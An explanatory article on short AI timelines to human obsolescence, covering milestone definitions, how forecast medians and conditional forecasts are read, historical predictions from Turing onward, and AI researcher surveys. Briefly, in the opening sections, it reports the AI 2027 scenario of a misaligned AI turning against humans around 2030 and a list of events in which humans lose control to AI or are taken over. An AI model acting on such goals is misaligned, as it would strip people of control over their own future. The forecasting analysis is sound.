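# Short AI timelines to human obsolescence: how the dates are argued and how they have moved

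## What is being dated, and how to read a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability. Computer scientists, economists, professional forecasters and essayists have published such forecasts since the 1950s, with dates ranging from a few years to more than a century ahead. A timeline is short if much of its probability falls within about ten years of publication. Many short timelines are about human obsolescence, a state in which machines do everything humans do, better or more cheaply, so that work, decisions or civilisation no longer depend on people.

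### Three senses of obsolescence

In the economic sense, humans are obsolete once machines do every kind of work better and more cheaply than people can. People could still own the machines, vote, and live well on what the machines produce. In the political sense, humans are obsolete once decisions no longer need them, either because people have handed the decisions over or because they have lost the power to take them back. In the civilisational sense, which is the broadest, humanity fades or something else replaces it, with extinction as the extreme case. Dan Faggella, who argues that machines will soon supersede humans, uses the word "attenuation" in this context.

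A society can reach one of these states without the others. If nobody needs to work but an elected parliament can still shut down a data centre, people are obsolete only economically. AI systems could also make all the important decisions while people still do jobs such as plumbing.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, has separate dates for separate stages. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, machines run most of the economy by about 2029. A misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could then move against humans as early as 2030, once it can survive without them. If its makers do align it, humans still rule, but power goes by default to a double-digit number of technology magnates and US officials, and most people have little say.

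In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) listed six events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines. One is the arrival of an AI system with some particular capability, and another is an effect on the physical world. Three concern control: AI running AI research with humans out of the loop, a "point of no return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a takeover that everyone can see. The last is the death of every human. Mowshowitz grants that people would lose control gradually, so the point of no return is a convenient fiction. That point could also come some time before the visible takeover, and a forecast of it would be very hard to score.

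Almost all published forecasts are for capabilities. To get from a capability to political or civilisational obsolescence, a forecaster also needs an argument about who controls the machines and what they are built to pursue. A capability date supports a date for obsolescence only as far as that argument holds.

### The milestones

Obsolescence is hard to check, so forecasters date milestones that stand in for it. The recurring ones, in rough order of difficulty, are the Automated Coder, AGI, TED-AI, high-level machine intelligence, full automation of labour and superintelligence.

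The forecasters behind *AI 2027* use the term Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach this point while its engineers are still worth their salaries, and the definition covers only programming. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a slightly later milestone, which Mowshowitz describes as able to take over AI research but not necessarily anything else.

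Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar of these terms and the least settled. Broadly, it means AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records, uses a stricter definition. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

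Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile and has no price limit. The AI Futures Project labels its TED-AI forecasts "AGI" in its charts, so charts of "AGI dates" from two organisations can show different milestones.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An AI could qualify as TED-AI without doing physical work and at any running cost, but HLMI also requires machines that can wire a new house for less than an electrician charges. Grace and colleagues excluded work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and told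 respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist while most people still had jobs, because firms had not yet bought the machines or the law forbade their use.

Full automation of labour (FAOL), in the same survey, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The definition again concerns feasibility. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so by definition FAOL requires little more than HLMI. It ranks higher in the order because respondents expect it much later.

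Superintelligence (ASI) means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It demands the highest level of thinking of these milestones, but it need not arrive last, because it doesn't require physical dexterity. An AI that can improve AI might reach it before anyone has built a robot that can do a plumber's job. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separated the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Evidence that came out in November 2026 changed his view a lot on the date of automation but only moderately on the acceleration. Research also requires experiments, and the computing power for them may run short however many artificial researchers there are. Someone who expects an SAR soon can therefore still be unsure about ASI.

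As of December 2026, AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Ordinary work inside companies is also messier than a test.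 The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' general capability scores, with records of real use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Same outlook, different dates

Suppose two people both expect AI to match top experts at desk work in 2032, robots to manage any manual job by 2048, and the last occupation to be automated in 2065. A journalist asks each of them when AI will replace humans. One takes the question to mean TED-AI and says 2032, while the other takes it to mean full automation of labour and says 2065. The journalist then reports that experts disagree by 33 years, even though the two have identical forecasts.

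Something similar happened in the survey by Grace and colleagues, where researchers from the same pool gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

Smaller changes in a definition also move the date. In a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser defined a version of HLMI with four adjustable settings. His machine had to cover 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, match the median paid worker in each, need no more than six months of training, and cost at most 10,000 times as much as the worker. He suggested that someone worried about jobs use 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. He suggested that someone worried about losing control of AI use a short list of occupations, including AI research, computer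 security and negotiation, and require the machine to match the 90th-percentile worker after one month of training, with no limit on cost.

The choice of cost limit alone can shift a forecast by years. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of running a given AI fell tenfold every two years. A machine that did a job at 10,000 times the human wage would come within the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the wage after about six and a half years, and would match the wage after eight. Forecasters with identical views of the technology would therefore give three different dates if one ignored cost, one used the Institute's limit and one required the machine to match the human wage.

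Muehlhauser complained that forecasts rarely came with this much detail, so anyone who pooled them might be averaging answers to radically different questions. He also noted that by the time machines reach human level at the last occupation on a list, they will probably be vastly better than humans at most of the others. So even if full automation is far off, enormous upheaval could come decades earlier.

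### Median, most likely year and the long tail

Once the milestone is fixed, a good forecast spreads its probability over many years. For example, an invented forecaster, Maria, might say in December 2026 that TED-AI has a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2033 and 75% by the end of 2045. The remaining 25% covers the chance that it arrives after 2045 or never.

Maria's median is 2033, meaning she thinks arrival by then is as likely as not. Her most likely year, or mode, is earlier, because she puts 25 percentage points on the three years from 2027 to 2029, about eight a year. She puts about six on each of the next four years and only about two on each of the twelve after that. If she gives 2028 the highest probability, 11%, she can consistently say that 2028 is the most likely year, that she would bet eight to one against it, and that her median is five years later.

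Most timelines have this lopsided shape because arrival could be any number of years away but cannot be in the past. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question, added that growth in computing power and the research workforce is projected to slow over time, which spreads the later probability over more years.

Newspapers mixed up two kinds of forecast date in the winter of 2025–26. The year in the title *AI 2027* was a most likely year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario, had median forecasts for AGI of 2028 and 2031 respectively when it came out. When the group released a new model, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old most likely year with a different kind of figure and reported that the forecast had moved much later. Kokotajlo's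 median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The new figure in those stories was the model's output with every uncertain input set to its middle value. This often differs from the model's median. To find the median, the forecasters run the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and take the date by which half the runs have reached the milestone.

"Median" can also refer to the middle answer from a panel, as when the Forecasting Research Institute reports what "the median expert" thinks. If each panellist's answer is itself a 50% year, the result is a median of medians, and it does not show how far apart the panellists were.

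A forecast changes as time passes, even when nothing surprising happens. Suppose 2029 ends without TED-AI. Maria gave that a 75% chance, so it hardly refutes her forecast. But she has to remove the 25% she had placed on those years and scale up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. Her chance of arrival by 2033 drops from 50% to 33%, and her median moves from 2033 to 2039. Her median has moved six years later in three years, though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. A forecaster whose median keeps moving later may have been too hopeful, or may only be doing this arithmetic. If the median stays the same as years pass without TED-AI, the forecaster must have seen something that made arrival look nearer.

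### What a forecast assumes

Many timelines are conditional. Grace and colleagues told people who answered the HLMI question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but gave no such instruction for the question about full automation of labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz says his own timelines get longer if the laboratories agree to pace themselves or governments pause the most advanced work.

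A conditional forecast like this can differ considerably from a forecast of what will happen. Suppose Maria gives a 50% chance by 2033 if nobody slows the work down, but also sees a 40% chance that governments will halt it soon and keep it halted past 2033. Her unconditional forecast for 2033 is then 60% of 50%, or 30%. A sceptic who says 30% may agree with her entirely about the technology but expect politicians to act. If governments do impose the halt, nobody will be able to check her 50%.

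A forecast can also be conditional on the event happening at all. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. If that does happen, the panel put the chance of its happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. The institute's headline for this result was a median of 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives the unconditional probabilities, which are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This is approximate, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it suggests that the panel's unconditional probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

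## Predictions of human-level machines from the 1950s to 2014

Enough early predictions of human-level machines have passed their target dates to be worth checking. Most were wrong, and sceptics often cite that record against today's short timelines.

### The first generation, 1950 to 1970

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, made the first well-known dated forecast. Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that the average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning.

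Turing based his argument on computer storage and programming time. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, thought that higher thinking used only a small part of it, and guessed that 10⁹ would be enough for the imitation game. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷, and electronic parts ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he saw programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people could produce a billion digits in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view.

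No computer played that well in 2000, and Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. That model had learned from examples, much as Turing suggested.

In a 1957 speech, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He had written the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, as Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) recounts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

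Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when a book reprinted it, but Muehlhauser (2016) dates it to an essay of 1960 and doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep the jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, meaning those where machines outperformed them least. If a scarce machine does sums a hundred times faster than a clerk but prunes roses only twice as fast as a gardener, its owner will use it for sums and keep paying the gardener. Simon expected people to keep work on rough ground, loosely defined problems and face-to-face service. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well. Simon wasn't forecasting mass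 unemployment, but his technical claim was false twenty years after either date, in 1980 and in 1985.

The shortest of the famous predictions may have been invented. It comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built in California. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also lists factual errors in the article. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had actually shared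 John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is thirty years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, repeatedly changed his predicted date for human-level machines. In 1959 he guessed twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gave the date as 1978. Good argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form, so most of the difficulty lay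 in matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more than one with a lizard's, and a machine with Newton's only slightly more than the baby's. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a better one, and science would advance explosively. Good acknowledged that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that searched for information, translated languages and wrote uninspired poetry.

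In 1965 I. J. Good gave better-than-even odds that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any human at every intellectual activity, before the century ended. By 1970 his central date was 1994, give or take ten years. In 1959 it had been 1979, so it moved 15 years later in 11 years. All these dates have passed. The 1965 forecast is the hardest to call wrong, because better-than-even odds allow for the event not happening.

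### Dates from computer hardware, 1988 to 2011

These failures made researchers wary. In 1984 some of them coined the term "AI winter" to warn colleagues against promising too much again. Muehlhauser reports that a large collection of published forecasts contained only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain.

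In 1988 Moravec predicted that computers would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. In 2009 he estimated that the price of such a computer would fall to $1,000 sometime between 2029 and 2039. It is too early to judge the second prediction. But one calculation that Muehlhauser cites, using a method associated with Moravec, found that brain-equivalent computing already cost about $3 an hour by 2015. If that is right, the hardware arrived within the period Moravec gave in 1988, but without human-level intelligence.

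In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued from progress in hardware that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year prediction for thirty years, so Vinge also gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The thirty years ended in 2023, but his range has four years left. In notes from 2003, printed in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he still found the range reasonable. He thought the best argument against his prediction was that programmers might never manage to organise powerful hardware into a mind.

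Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who also extrapolated from computing power, has long said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Computers have already met Turing's five-minute standard, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

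Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AGI on his blog at the end of 2011. His most likely year was 2025 and his mean was 2028, assuming nothing like a nuclear war. The distribution he specified, a lopsided curve called a log-normal, has a median of about 2027. The year 2025 has passed without AGI by the stricter definitions, but that is little evidence against his forecast, which put more than half the probability on later years.

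Legg's 2028, Kurzweil's 2029 and the end of Vinge's range in 2030 all look close to right today, given how fast METR's time horizons are growing. It would not be very surprising if these dates turned out to be right, or if they were wrong by a decade. Even a correct date would, on its own, be weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the published dates were so scattered that some were bound to be nearly right.

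### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first well-known attempt to study such forecasts in bulk. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of these to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer where a source reported the views of many experts. If a prediction gave a date only for partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unadjusted.

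These rules made the dates comparable, but they also mixed different milestones and hid the forecasters' uncertainty. Anyone grading old forecasts has few good options. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that long-range forecasts on all subjects were often too vague to judge, and that the facts needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find.

Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 gave a date for AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They rejected the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Their best-known conclusion was that experts did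 no better than non-experts.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. The pair had used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" seems to have meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a layperson's reliance on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecaster's background:

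| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. Still, people working on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict human-level machines in 10 to 25 years. After the correction, predictions still clustered, except among "others", but the finding that experts and laypeople made similar predictions no longer held.

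AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative. It found only two substantial biases plausible, both favouring early dates: that optimists are more likely to become experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close-knit group of 1990s futurists (18) and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 (23).

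### Do past failures count against present forecasts?

The failure of past predictions of human-level AI does not show that present ones will fail too, though this is a common argument. Until an event happens, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, whether the event is a day or a century away. On the day before the Wright brothers flew, everyone who had given an earlier date for powered flight was wrong.

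Repeated failures are evidence against the method that produced them. Suppose someone in 1957 thought it equally likely that leading AI researchers had good intuition, so that half their dates would prove right, or nearly worthless intuition, so that one in twenty would. After three misses, that person should put the probability of good intuition at only about 13%. But this calculation treats the misses as independent. If Simon, Minsky and Good all went wrong for the same reason, the three misses count as little more than one, and the probability falls only to about 34%.

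The early researchers shared assumptions. Many believed that a program that captured the essence of great chess would capture the core of human thought. Later forecasters were not independent either. Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations were well known, and Muehlhauser suspects they influenced many later expert judgements.

Intuition looks like a poor guide on this record. Muehlhauser noticed that the median published forecast had moved later by roughly a year for every year that passed. He suggested that people say "10 to 50 years" when they have no idea when a technology will come, because anything sooner seems to need a clear path and anything later feels overconfident. Such a forecast gives almost no information about the date. That is a reason to be less certain, as Armstrong and Sotala also advised, but not a reason to expect AI late, because a wider spread of dates puts more probability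 on the early years too.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence about methods that nobody had then, such as extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. Simon had a handful of programs that played games and proved theorems, but no measure of how fast they were improving. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh rated explicit models above expert judgement in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, partly on the evidence of five case studies.

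In 1982 *Fortune* magazine described the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a simple program that works can be built up into a truly intelligent one. Newer forecasts that extrapolate from test scores to real jobs may rest on the same assumption, and the gap that Naam found between estimated time horizons and real use suggests that the concern still applies. Hardware forecasts have a different weakness. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind, the steady work that project managers can schedule, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, and they thought nobody could predict when that would happen. Forecasts that extrapolate computing power to a date for AI assume that only grind remains.

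### Grading the sceptics

Until human-level AI arrives, anyone who says "not yet" is right, even if their reasons are bad. Judging sceptics fairly therefore means examining their reasons and their narrower claims, which can be proved wrong sooner.

The best-known case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that people sense what is relevant and cope with ambiguity without following explicit rules, so programs built from such rules would stall after their easy early successes. Most AI researchers ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser had expected to side with them, but he judged the report's criticisms largely correct and "for roughly the right reasons".

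Dreyfus was less careful about the scope of his claim, often writing that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers programmed with explicit rules. Today's models, which learn from examples, run on digital computers and do much of what he said such machines could not. He was mostly right about the methods of the 1960s but mostly wrong about digital computers in general. He also lost a game of chess to a computer in 1967, two years after disparaging the chess programs of the day.

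Another sceptic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that computers could not translate because translation needs intuition, and he has been proved wrong. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said the same year that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which no single component had a simple, describable job. That description fits a modern neural network reasonably well. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% correctly predicted that human-level machines were more than fifty years away.

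More recent doubts have had less time to be tested. In 2016 Muehlhauser confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years, and it did not. The journalist Dylan Matthews writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he thought his acquaintances were making a pretty bad bet when they staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He now says the bet paid off more than he could have imagined.

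## Surveys of AI researchers

Armstrong and Sotala's collection contained only predictions that people had chosen to publish. A survey avoids that selection by asking a large group of researchers, most of whom have never written about the future of AI, the same question and combining their answers.

The newest large survey comes from AI Impacts, which has questioned authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 wave, and its subtitle describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The responses date from a time when METR's time horizons were still about an hour or less. At the end of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the project, still described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2023 wave was larger and produced the date that writers usually quote, a 50% chance of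 high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047.

### From Michie's poll to the 2023 survey

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, and 42% put human-level machines more than fifty years away, the longest period on his short list of options. He didn't ask for probabilities, so the results don't distinguish confident answers from guesses. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

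By January 2015, AI Impacts had counted twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The best known is by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They approached 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. The response rate varied from 65% at the AGI conferences to 10% in the Greek association.

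Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that matches or beats the typical person in most professions. They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, and asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the 29 highly cited authors who replied, the medians were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Bostrom summarised the survey in a 2014 book, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) still cites it for a date of around 2040–2050.

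The sample is weak because about two thirds of the replies came from the three conferences, whose subjects attract people who already take human-level AI seriously. The highly cited authors represent the field better, but the sample included only 29 of them.

AI Impacts tried to remove this problem by writing to every author it could reach from a fixed list of conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, for which Grace's team contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, wrote to around 20,000 people and offered $50 for a completed survey.

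| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The surveys in the top two rows define HLMI differently, so the 21-year difference between them doesn't mean that researchers became more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts kept the name HLMI but set a far harder standard, which covers every task.

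AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so changes between its surveys are more informative. The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was released. The wider pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the drop, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. The drop was also statistically significant (p = 0.0001) when they tested it among respondents who had named years for given probabilities.

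Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average, the expected date for these came forward by only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had first asked about in 2016, researchers in 2023 expected 15 later than their predecessors had. Part of this shift was unavoidable, since a task that people expected by 2020 and still thought undone in 2023 could only move later. Oddly, though, forecasts for a machine that could do all the tasks moved earlier over the same period. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their estimates of particular problems.

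Grace and colleagues also derived a date indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. If a researcher has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another twenty years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question. The calculation doesn't account for acceleration, but 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

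The 2023 respondents were cautious about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty. When respondents were asked whether AI that does nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, the median answer was "even chance". Researchers in a smaller set of interviews seem to have found the idea more natural. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they differed widely on when it would come and how fast.

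### How thousands of answers become one date

Grace's team randomly gives each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys one of two versions of the timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities version, people say how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent therefore gives three points rather than a full probability curve, and about half never name a 50% year.

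Either way, the team has three points for each person, each pairing a year with a probability. It then finds the gamma curve that passes closest to them. A gamma curve climbs from zero towards 100%, and two adjustable settings control how soon and how steeply it does so. The team then averages everyone's curves at each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In an invented example, Ada and Ben get the fixed-probabilities version. Ada answers 3, 10 and 23 years for the three probabilities, and Ben answers 6, 20 and 46. Chloe gets the fixed-years version and gives a 1% chance within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 15% within 40. She doesn't say when the chance reaches 50%, but the gamma curve that best fits her answers reaches that point after about a century.

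| Years from the survey | Ada | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 21% | 1% | 24% |
| 20 | 85% | 50% | 5% | 47% |
| 40 | 99% | 85% | 15% | 66% |

The average probability passes 50% after about 22 years, so a survey taken in 2023 would report 2045. Averaging the number of years each of the three people gave for a 50% chance would have produced 43 years instead, because Chloe's answer of 100 years would have raised the average.

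Different people's forecasts determine the early and late ends of the average curve. The curve reaches 10% after about five years, and roughly three quarters of that comes from Ada. It takes about 145 years to reach 90%, because Chloe remains uncertain long after Ada and Ben have become certain. The real survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 is an average of this kind, so it could equally come from a minority who expect HLMI very soon or from a general belief that the chance is one in ten.

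Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and questioned several of these steps. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits were poor. For example, one respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined result hardly changed.

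The averaging matters more, because an average of probabilities barely reflects how strongly a sceptic doubts that something will happen soon. If one person gives a 10% chance and a sceptic gives 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the sceptic gives 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%. Adamczewski preferred the median, which takes the middle probability for each year, though he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also combined the questions on HLMI and full automation of labour (FAOL), giving them equal weight.

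| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun of the original method gave a FAOL date of 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The year 2843 comes from respondents who think full automation is extremely remote, and whose answers keep the average below 80% for centuries. Chloe's answers have the same effect on a smaller scale.

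A single date also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. For the two questions together, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. The shaded band in the original charts is much narrower than this range because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average. It would narrow further with more respondents, even if they disagreed just as much. Adamczewski would rather people quoted two points, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, than a single year for 50%.

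### How the wording changes the answer

Because Grace's team assigned the versions at random, any large difference between the answers must come from the wording. In 2023, the median respondent who got the fixed-probabilities version gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Respondents who got the fixed-years version gave a median chance of 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After curve fitting, the 50% point came at 17 years for the first version and 34 for the second. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

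The two versions probably get different answers because they give people different starting points. Someone asked to name a year for 50% assumes that HLMI will come and thinks about when, while someone asked about "10 years" starts from a date that feels close and thinks about whether anything so strange could happen by then. Neither version is obviously the right one, so Grace and colleagues combine them, which makes 2047 a compromise between two groups of answers that lie 17 years apart. The drop since 2022 is still visible despite this gap, since even the slower version's 34 years was shorter than the 37 that the combined answers had given a year earlier.

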